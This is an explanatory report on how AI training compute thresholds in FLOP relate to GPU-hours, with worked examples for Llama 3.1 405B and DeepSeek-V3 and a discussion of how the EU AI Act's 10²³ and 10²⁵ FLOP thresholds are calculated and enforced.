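# Training compute thresholds in FLOP and in hardware-hours: how one is converted into the other, and whether the result can be enforced

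## Operations, hardware time and the factors that connect them

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Several governments use it to decide which models fall under stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using this measure. More compute tends to produce more capable models, developers can estimate the figure before release, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall on the companies with the most money.

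Some proposals count hardware instead, as a number of chips or as hours of chip use. Hardware use is easier to observe from outside, since a data-centre owner knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but usually not how many operations those chips performed. Comparing the two kinds of threshold, or enforcing one with evidence about the other, requires converting hours into operations. The conversion depends on how fast the chips actually worked, which differs from one training run to the next.

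### Counts, speeds and chip time

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. The number of operations is given in FLOP, and the speed at which hardware performs them is given in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Many papers use the abbreviations "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" loosely, which can make it unclear whether a number of operations or a speed is meant.

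A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip in use or reserved for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most developers train.) Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days, or 480 GPU-hours. The figure combines the number of chips with how long they ran, but leaves out which chip was used, what it computed and how much of the time it was idle. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that 20 GPU-days now amount to far more operations than they did a decade earlier. A footnote in the draft of that guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, compares the unit to "travel-days", which cover different distances on foot, on a horse and in a car.

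Developers can calculate the FLOP of a training run with either of two formulas, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. The European Commission has adopted both for the AI Act.

### The architecture-based estimate

Most of a language model's computation is large matrix multiplications. The chip multiplies each parameter (a number set during training) by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter. A layer connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has about a million parameters and takes about two million FLOP. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a model with P parameters therefore takes about 2P FLOP.

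Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. For every layer the chip calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and then how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the earlier layers can be corrected in turn. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass thus takes about 4P, the two passes together take 6P, and training on D tokens takes

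C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula is an approximation even when P and D are known exactly. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, P must count only the parameters active for that token. Looking up a token in the model's embedding table uses parameters but no arithmetic. The most important omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text, because that work depends on the text's length as well as the model's size.

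*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it, following Google's method for its PaLM model. The cost per token becomes

6P + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

where width is the size of the vector that represents each token inside the model. Since P grows with the number of layers times the square of the width, the share that 6PD leaves out rises with the length of the text and falls as models get wider. Published counts vary accordingly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2% of its pretraining operations, helped by a scheme that stops tokens from attending across document boundaries. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts every operation type separately, finds 18.8% for a model of half a billion parameters and 26.5% for one of 130 million. Models near a legal threshold are much wider than these last two, so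 for them the error should usually be small. Training mostly on very long texts would change that, and Erben and colleagues recommend a finer formula for sequences above 100,000 tokens.

### The hardware-based estimate

The other formula needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved on average. N × L is chip time, the same quantity that GPU-hours express. Multiplying it by H gives the most operations the chips could have performed in that time, and multiplying that result by U gives the number they performed.

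Peak throughput comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which derives it from the chip's design. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, reconstruct the figure for the H100, a widely used Nvidia training chip. It has 132 processing blocks. Each can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers in its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and those circuits run at up to 1,830 million cycles per second:

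132 × 4,096 × 1,830,000,000 ≈ 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s

A chip's peak throughput depends on the number format, which fixes how many bits represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the peak. The H100's peak is 989 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and about 1,979 in the 8-bit format FP8. When a developer mixes formats within one run, neither peak applies, so Pedersen and colleagues use an average weighted by the operations done in each format. If half the operations run in a format with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s and half in one with 5,000, the blended peak is about 3,333, not the simple average of 3,750, because the chip spends longer on the slower half.

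Real training runs stay well below peak throughput. The clock rate in the H100 calculation is a maximum, and power and temperature controls lower it under load. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1,352 million cycles per second. At that rate, even tensor cores that never paused would reach only 74% of the data-sheet figure. In practice they do pause, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips across the network, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak as the usual range for language models.

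### Two ways to count utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated ones. Developers often repeat operations deliberately to save memory, discarding intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. If the forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes 2F and a full repeat of the forward pass adds another F, so the chips execute 4F where the mathematics requires 3F. HFU is then a third higher than MFU. Pedersen and colleagues found such a case in a video-generating model trained on 256 chips. The software reported 26% utilisation, while readings from the chips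 indicated 34%. Adding the repeated pass to the software's count raised it to 33%.

This difference can decide whether a run crosses a threshold. A run that requires 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the model's mathematics executes 10²⁵ if the developer repeats every forward pass. Chips also multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and pad incomplete tiles with zeros. In the same team's tests, this padding added 2–3% to the FLOP count on average for large matrices of convenient dimensions, and about 5% for others.

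A hardware-based estimate can't independently check an architecture-based one if its MFU was calculated from the same operation count. If a developer reports an MFU based on 6P operations per token, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out when that MFU is put into the hardware formula. The result is 6P × tokens per second × seconds, or 6PD, which reproduces the architecture-based estimate and any errors in it. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chip.

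Those errors can be large. One job that Pedersen and colleagues examined, which ran on 288 GPUs, had a reported MFU of 54%, while the chip counters indicated about 26%. The training software counted operations as if parts of the model used vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the design had reduced them to 512, so the software overstated the total roughly threefold. Correcting the count lowered the reported MFU to 18%.

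The two estimates tend to agree when their inputs are sound. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the values. They still describe both as approximations, because compilers, drivers and the chip's instruction set affect what actually runs. They suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

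### Exact, measured and nominal factors

Converting inches to millimetres is simpler than converting FLOP to hardware-hours because inches and millimetres both measure length, so a single fixed number relates them. One inch is exactly 25.4 mm. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a conversion factor between units as a ratio of two units "for quantities of the same kind". *Appendix E. General Tables of Units of Measurement* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such a factor as one that changes the unit "without changing the quantity".

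The factor between feet and metres is exact because it is set by agreement, not by measurement. Until 1959 the United States defined the foot as 1200/3937 of a metre. It then switched to exactly 0.3048 metres, according to NIST's guide to metric units, and kept the old factor only for land surveys.

Computing also has exact conversions. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Because the definition fixes the speed and a day has 86,400 seconds, the unit always equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. (Epoch AI rounds it to 10²⁰, which is 16% too high.)

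A GPU-hour measures hardware time and a FLOP count measures arithmetic, so converting one into the other requires a speed, in FLOP per GPU-hour, which the definition of a GPU-hour does not specify. That speed depends on the chip, the number format, the software, the network between the chips and the design of the model. It can still vary widely when some of these are held constant. Pedersen and colleagues collected 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s with the same training software. Mean MFU was 25%, but the average was 12% for the jobs on 1,536 chips and 35% for those on 1,024. In another case, on 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option switched on, and removing it raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5 with the same chips and the same model.

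A developer can measure the speed of one run. The *Beam* report gives an MFU of 21% for steady training on Nvidia B300 chips, against a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, and 18% once it includes the slow steps after each restart. This works out at 1.70 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour in the steady state and 1.46 × 10¹⁸ on average. These measured factors are good evidence about Beam's training but weak evidence about other developers' training. They also cover only the steps that the chips executed, so hours spent waiting for data would further reduce the FLOP obtained per reserved GPU-hour.

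Without measurements, an analyst has to assume one utilisation value for a whole class of runs. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Metrologists call such figures nominal. JCGM defines a *nominal quantity value* as a "rounded or approximate value" that guides the use of an instrument, like the 100 Ω marked on a standard resistor. A data-sheet peak is similar, since it helps buyers compare chips but does not report how a particular chip performed. Multiplying the peak by an assumed utilisation therefore gives a nominal conversion factor.

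An authority can also fix a nominal conversion factor by decree, as the International Astronomical Union did in its *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). Astronomers often express the size and brightness of stars as multiples of the Sun's, but different researchers used different solar values, and their results disagreed for that reason alone. *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (2016), which explains the vote, attributes these disagreements to the lack of a standard. The resolution set the nominal solar luminosity at exactly 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts and cautioned that the new constants were "conversion factors only" and not the Sun's true properties.

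A regulator could likewise declare that every H100-hour counts as a fixed number of FLOP. Everyone would then calculate the same FLOP total from the same hours, which is valuable in law, but the conversion would not be accurate. The astronomers' constant is within about 0.01% of the best measurement of the Sun available in 2015, whereas utilisation varies threefold between ordinary training runs.

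### Conventions and facts about the run

Some inputs to both formulas are conventions that could change without any change in what the chips did. One is the count of two FLOP per parameter, for a multiplication and an addition. Chips usually perform both as a single instruction, a fused multiply-add. Nvidia counts this as two operations in its data sheets, and Epoch AI follows that convention, but some software tools count it as one. Combining a count from such a tool with a data-sheet peak halves the apparent utilisation. The peak is also a convention, since it assumes a maximum clock rate and a stated number format. Some data sheets also list a higher peak for matrices in which a fixed share of the entries are zero, a figure that Epoch AI considers irrelevant to training. Whoever counts the operations also has to choose whether to include attention or repeated operations.

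Other inputs are facts about the run: how many chips the developer used, for how long, and in which number format, how many active parameters the model had, and how many tokens it processed. These have correct values, though someone with access to the records can still get them wrong.

Utilisation is the measured speed of the chips as a percentage of a conventional peak. The peak cancels out of the product H × U as long as both terms use the same one. If they don't, the error can be serious. In one long run on 6,144 Nvidia GB200 chips, engineers sometimes switched from mixed formats to BF16 only. Pedersen and colleagues report that throughput stayed roughly constant but utilisation rose, because the BF16 peak is lower. An analyst who multiplied the utilisation from the BF16 periods by the peak for mixed formats would have overestimated the number of operations.

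### An H100-hour in FLOP

At its BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, an H100 could perform at most

989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

in one hour. At that rate 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 million H100-hours. At 20% utilisation it takes about 14.0 million, at 40% about 7.0 million and at 60% about 4.7 million. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, that is the difference between 58 days and 20.

An inspector would more often have to convert hardware-hours into FLOP than the reverse. If the records show only that a run used 7.0 million H100-hours, it may have performed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation, 10²⁵ at 40% or 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 60%. The inspector could not tell from the hours alone whether the run exceeded a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

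The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows the chip and the format. The table varies both and holds utilisation at 40%. The B300's peak comes from the *Beam* report, and the other peaks come from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference page where they were checked in February 2026.

| Chip and format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Most FLOP in one hour | Hours for 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
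|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, BF16 | 312 | 1.12 × 10¹⁸ | 22.3 million |
| Nvidia H100, BF16 | 989 | 3.56 × 10¹⁸ | 7.0 million |
| AMD MI300X, BF16 | 1,307 | 4.71 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 million |
| Nvidia H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 7.12 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 million |
| Nvidia B300, BF16 | 2,250 | 8.10 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 million |

At the same utilisation, a B300 performs about as many operations in one hour as an A100 does in seven. Converting hours to H100-equivalents would remove most of that spread, but not the uncertainty about utilisation. The two H100 rows describe the same hardware, and the rental bills could be identical. A developer who moves to FP8 rarely gets the full doubling, because some operations stay in wider formats and the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

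## Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3: converting disclosed GPU-hours into FLOP

Few developers publish both the hardware time of a training run and the design of the model, so outsiders can seldom calculate its FLOP from each. Two large runs from 2024 are exceptions: Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July, and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at any plausible utilisation, but whether DeepSeek-V3 does depends on which peak throughput the analyst chooses.

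| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion of 671 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Chips | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| Number format | BF16 | mostly FP8, the rest BF16 or FP32 |
| Reported MFU, against the BF16 peak | 38–43% | 39–44% |

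The Llama figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024), except for the GPU-hours, which are in the model card, the fact sheet Meta published with the model. The DeepSeek figures come from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), except for the MFU, which is from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025).

### Llama's operation count

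Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that every parameter is active for every token. The architecture-based estimate is therefore simple:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published the same total, probably using the same formula, so the match confirms the inputs but is not a second measurement.

The formula leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues made a fuller count that includes it and got 4.06 × 10²⁵, which puts the simple figure about 6% too low. The dimensions in Meta's paper show where the difference comes from. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and most of its training used sequences of 8,192 tokens. The attention term from the PaLM method is then

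12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 ≈ 0.20 × 10¹² FLOP per token

compared with 2.43 × 10¹² for 6P, an addition of about 8%. Nvidia, which distributes a speed benchmark based on this model, uses nearly the same value, 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens.

Late in training, Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages up to about 131,000 tokens. At that length the attention term is 16 times larger and exceeds 6P. This phase used about 800 billion tokens, some 5% of the total. If all of them had run at the full length, the whole training run would have taken about 4.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so half of the attention calculation is unnecessary, and good software skips most of that half. Halving the attention term lowers the total to 4.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the fuller count by Erben and colleagues.

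A smaller doubt is whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion from the long-sequence phase, which Meta's paper describes as following the training on 15.6 trillion. If they don't, 6PD rises to 4.0 × 10²⁵. The total stays well above 10²⁵ under all of these choices.

### Llama's H100-hours

At the BF16 peak, Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours could have yielded at most

30.84 × 10⁶ × 3.56 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

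An outsider who knew only the hours and the chip would have to assume a utilisation. The usual range for language models is 20% to 60%, which gives an estimate between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation would have to be below about 9% for the run to fall under the 10²⁵ threshold, and above 91% for it to exceed a threshold of 10²⁶, so the hours and the chip are enough to place Llama between the two.

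Dividing the operation count by the maximum gives the run's average utilisation over all the hours on the model card, which is about 35% for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported an MFU of 38–43%, and three things could explain the difference.

One is the operation count, because an MFU that includes attention should not be compared with a total that omits it. With attention included, the total is 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the achieved utilisation rises to 37%.

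Lost time accounts for more. Meta measured its MFU while the chips were training, at 430 TFLOP/s per chip on 8,192 chips, 400 on 16,384, and 380 on 16,384 with the longest sequences. But the job did not run continuously. Over 54 days Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. Maintenance and deliberate changes caused 47, and Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. All the chips work on each step together, so one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. The chips then repeat the steps completed since that save, so the GPU-hours include the same work twice.

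Meta puts its "effective training time" at more than 90% of the elapsed time. A speed of 400 TFLOP/s over 90% of the reported hours gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 2% of the fuller count. The match is partly luck, because 90% is a lower bound and 400 is only one of the three speeds, but it shows that ordinary stoppages are large enough to explain the gap. Erben and colleagues cite a much smaller estimated loss from hardware failures alone, about 1% of MFU. If that is right, most of the remaining gap must come from other stoppages or from the third possible cause, which is what the reported hours include.

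Meta defines training time as "the total GPU time required for training each model" and does not divide it into stages. After pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, developers adjust the model's behaviour during post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one part of Llama's post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training total. Meta also had the model generate many candidate answers from which to select examples. If the model card's hours include that work, they include chip time that 6PD does not cover.

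### DeepSeek-V3's operation count

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its architecture-based estimate is

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The number of active parameters therefore matters more here than any other input, and a regulator could not infer it from the model's total size.

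As with Llama, including attention raises the count. The simple formula gives 222 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion for sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the whole of pre-training. Their figure counts only comparisons with earlier tokens. Some training software counts the full attention calculation, including the half that a chip can skip. Under that convention, the speed that DeepSeek's engineers report for the same training rises by 12%, from 385 to 432 TFLOP/s per chip, and the MFU rises from 38.9% to 43.7%. The total becomes 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the chips did the same work.

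### DeepSeek-V3's H800-hours

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with US export rules. It has slower links between chips, at 400 GB/s instead of 900, and lower performance in a 64-bit format that matters little for AI. Its BF16 peak is the same as the H100's. DeepSeek's figures confirm this, since 432 TFLOP/s at 43.7% utilisation implies a peak of about 988 TFLOP/s.

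The company trained largely in FP8, so an analyst might reasonably use the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, the value that the European Commission assumes, the hours give

2.788 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is less than 1% below the threshold and three times the result of 6PD. With the BF16 peak, the same hours convert to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows both calculations for a range of utilisations, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so any value above 1 exceeds the threshold.

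| Assumed utilisation | Llama 3.1 405B, BF16 peak | DeepSeek-V3, BF16 peak | DeepSeek-V3, FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| 6PD, for comparison | 3.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the BF16 peak, DeepSeek-V3's training compute stays below 10²⁵ FLOP even at an impossible 100% utilisation, but with the FP8 peak it crosses that threshold at just over 50% utilisation. An inspector who knew only the GPU-hours and that the developer had used FP8 could not rule out that the run exceeded the threshold.

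### The peak for a run in mixed formats

DeepSeek-V3 was trained in a mix of precisions, so neither peak describes the whole run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the large matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers ran in FP8, in both the forward and the backward pass. DeepSeek kept several other parts in BF16 or FP32 because they are sensitive to rounding errors or need little compute: attention, the embedding and output layers, normalisation, and the small networks that choose which experts handle each token.

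An average weighted by operations, like the one Pedersen and colleagues use, would give a definite peak only if we knew how many operations ran in each format. If 90% of operations ran in FP8 and 10% in BF16, the blended peak would be about 1,800 TFLOP/s, and if the split were 80% to 20%, it would be about 1,650 TFLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, these peaks give 9.0 × 10²⁴ and 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still more than twice any of the operation counts.

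The peak is therefore only part of the problem. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was also much lower than 50% when measured against a peak suited to FP8. The reported speeds of 385 and 432 TFLOP/s are 19% and 22% of 1,979 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek's engineers describe several reasons. On these chips, the FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products, which is too few for stable training. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to slower general-purpose circuits after every 128 elements and completed the addition there in FP32. Also, because the links between chips are slow, up to 20 of each chip's processing blocks handled communication during training, or about 15% of them if the H800 has the same 132 blocks as the H100.

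DeepSeek reported its MFU of 43.7% against the BF16 peak, even though it did most of the arithmetic in FP8. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 43.7% of the FP8 peak would give 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct total.

When a chip runs several number formats at once and outsiders cannot separate the work done in each, Erben and colleagues propose using the peak throughput of the smallest format. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the total, but accept the error because it is on the cautious side. For DeepSeek-V3, at 50% utilisation, the rule gives an estimate close to the threshold, although the run was at a third of it.

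### What DeepSeek's hours cover

DeepSeek divides its 2.788 million GPU-hours into 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total excludes earlier research and trial runs. This may be the right scope for a threshold on one model's training, and Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out abandoned experiments. But someone who read a data centre's records would also see the excluded hours, and would need DeepSeek's help to tell them apart from the final run.

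The pre-training figure also seems to include no time for interruptions. The company gives a rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the 2,664,000 hours it reports. The throughput that Zhao and colleagues report, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, gives almost the same total. This suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a steady training rate by the number of tokens rather than adding up the hours for which it had reserved the chips. The omission may be small, since the company describes the run as very stable and never had to return to an earlier state because training had gone wrong. Still, "GPU-hours" probably means something different in the two disclosures, because Meta's hours include at least some time in which the chips did no useful training and DeepSeek's may include none.

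Multiplying the 2.664 million pre-training GPU-hours by the reported speed of 385 TFLOP/s gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the operation count that includes attention. DeepSeek's engineers derived the 385 TFLOP/s from the same 250 billion FLOP per token used in that count, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

### Agreement between the two estimates in other models

DeepSeek-V3's threefold discrepancy is unusual, since Epoch AI's work from 2022 found at most a factor of two. A newer comparison by Erben and colleagues covers 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both estimates. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

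That standard deviation is large for an average of 1.4. If each ratio is the higher estimate divided by the lower, every ratio is at least 1. Ratios between 1 and 2 that averaged 1.4 could not have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so the two estimates must have differed by more than a factor of two for at least one of the 23 models. The typical error is modest, but Epoch AI's factor of two is not a safe upper limit.

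The method may also look more accurate on these 23 models than it would on others. Developers who publish all the necessary details have probably measured them carefully, and a regulator would more often need the conversion for developers who have not.

To limit the error, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each. For DeepSeek-V3, combining 3.3 × 10²⁴ with 9.9 × 10²⁴ gives 5.7 × 10²⁴, which is safely below the threshold. But this is 1.7 times the count from 6PD, because averaging a sound estimate with a poor one retains part of the error. The discrepancy may be more useful to a regulator than the mean, because a threefold difference needs explaining. Here the explanation would be the choice of peak and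 utilisation.

Erben and colleagues also argue that errors of this size matter little, since thresholds operate on a scale of tenfold differences and doubling an estimate only turns 2 × 10²⁵ into 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is true for a run like Llama's, but the same error would put a run whose true total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP above the 10²⁵ threshold.

### Utilisation in reinforcement learning

Both worked examples consist almost entirely of pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of its reported hours. Since then, developers have put more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and is trained to favour those that score well. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the computation for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length. They say they would probably not have expected such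 a shift a year earlier.

Reinforcement learning uses chips differently from pre-training because the model has to generate text. In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. In generation, each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip must fetch parameters and stored results about the earlier text, and it does little arithmetic with them before the next fetch. Developers can generate many texts side by side so that the chip uses each fetched parameter for all of them, but it still has to read the stored results for each text separately. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed then becomes the main limit instead of arithmetic speed, and that how fast the model can generate samples is a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. They do not give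 a utilisation figure for it.

Suppose that pre-training achieves 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning 10%, and that reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of the operations. Reinforcement learning then takes half of the GPU-hours, and utilisation over the whole run is 25%. An analyst who applied the pre-training figure of 40% to all the hours would overestimate the FLOP by a factor of 1.6. If reinforcement learning made up half of the operations, overall utilisation would drop to 16%, below the usual range for language models, and the overestimate would reach a factor of 2.5. The 10% is an assumption, but the analyst would overestimate the FLOP whenever reinforcement learning had lower utilisation than pre-training.

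The architecture-based estimate, 6PD, has the opposite weakness. It leaves out the compute used to generate tokens, about 2P FLOP each for a forward pass, because D includes only the tokens on which the model trained. The omitted compute can exceed the compute counted. For its post-training data, Meta typically had Llama write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. If the answers are of equal length, generating them takes 20P to 60P FLOP for every token kept, compared with 6P for training on it. The imbalance was greater in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move took 10¹¹, a ratio of more than 500 to 1.

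For such runs, the two methods can disagree even when every input is accurate, because the GPU-hours include the generation and the simple formula does not. An analyst can correct the formula by adding 2P FLOP for each generated token, but needs to know how many tokens the model generated and discarded. Developers have less reason to publish that number than the size of their training data.

### How often developers disclose their hardware

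Most models are released without enough information to repeat either calculation. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They searched each model's card, code repository and research paper for signs of the chips used in training, and found none for more than 40% of the models.

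Even for the remaining models, developers disclose less than a conversion requires. The search counted indirect evidence, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. This identifies the manufacturer but not the chip, so the peak throughput is unknown. The audit also did not cover the number of chips or the hours of use, so the share of models with usable GPU-hours is probably much smaller.

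Popular downloads include many small models that no compute threshold would affect, so the audit is only indirect evidence about the largest runs. Information about those runs is no better. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for just 38% of the closed models it covers, and that some of those records do not come from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used chips from several manufacturers, but neither discloses which chips trained which model.

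DeepSeek trained V3 on a single type of Nvidia chip and published the GPU-hours, but compute for its successor, V4, may be harder to calculate. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which the company has not confirmed in its documentation. A total in GPU-hours across two kinds of chip has no single peak throughput, so converting it into FLOP would require separate hours and a separate utilisation for each.

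## The EU AI Act: a FLOP threshold with an official conversion formula

The European Union sets its threshold in FLOP and has published two formulas for calculating the total. One starts from hardware-hours, so developers have an official way to convert hours into a legally relevant number. That formula also needs a utilisation figure, and in one of the European Commission's worked examples, the choice of that figure determines whether the model falls above or below a threshold.

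### The lines at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act places duties on every "provider" of a general-purpose model. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

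These extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a stand-in for these capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text in force on 27 July 2026, whose second paragraph presumes that a model has them when the "cumulative amount of computation" used for its training is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

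The Act gives no number for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion, which is that the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is above the compute threshold but does not count as general-purpose, because it can do only one narrow task.

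The European Commission issued the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission wanted the line to match the compute typically used for a model with one billion parameters. It raised the figure after dropping several reference models that universities and non-profits had trained for research, which it considered unrepresentative. Eight unnamed models remain:

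| Model | Parameters | Input to the calculation | Commission's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² |
| B, images | 1 billion | 200,000 A100-hours | 10²³ |
| C, language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| D, language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| E, language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ |
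| F, language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| G, language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| H, language | 1 billion | 370,000 H100-hours | 6.5 × 10²³ |

The Commission used 6PD for six of the models and GPU-hours for Models B and H, whose results are the most open to doubt.

### Notification and rebuttal

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

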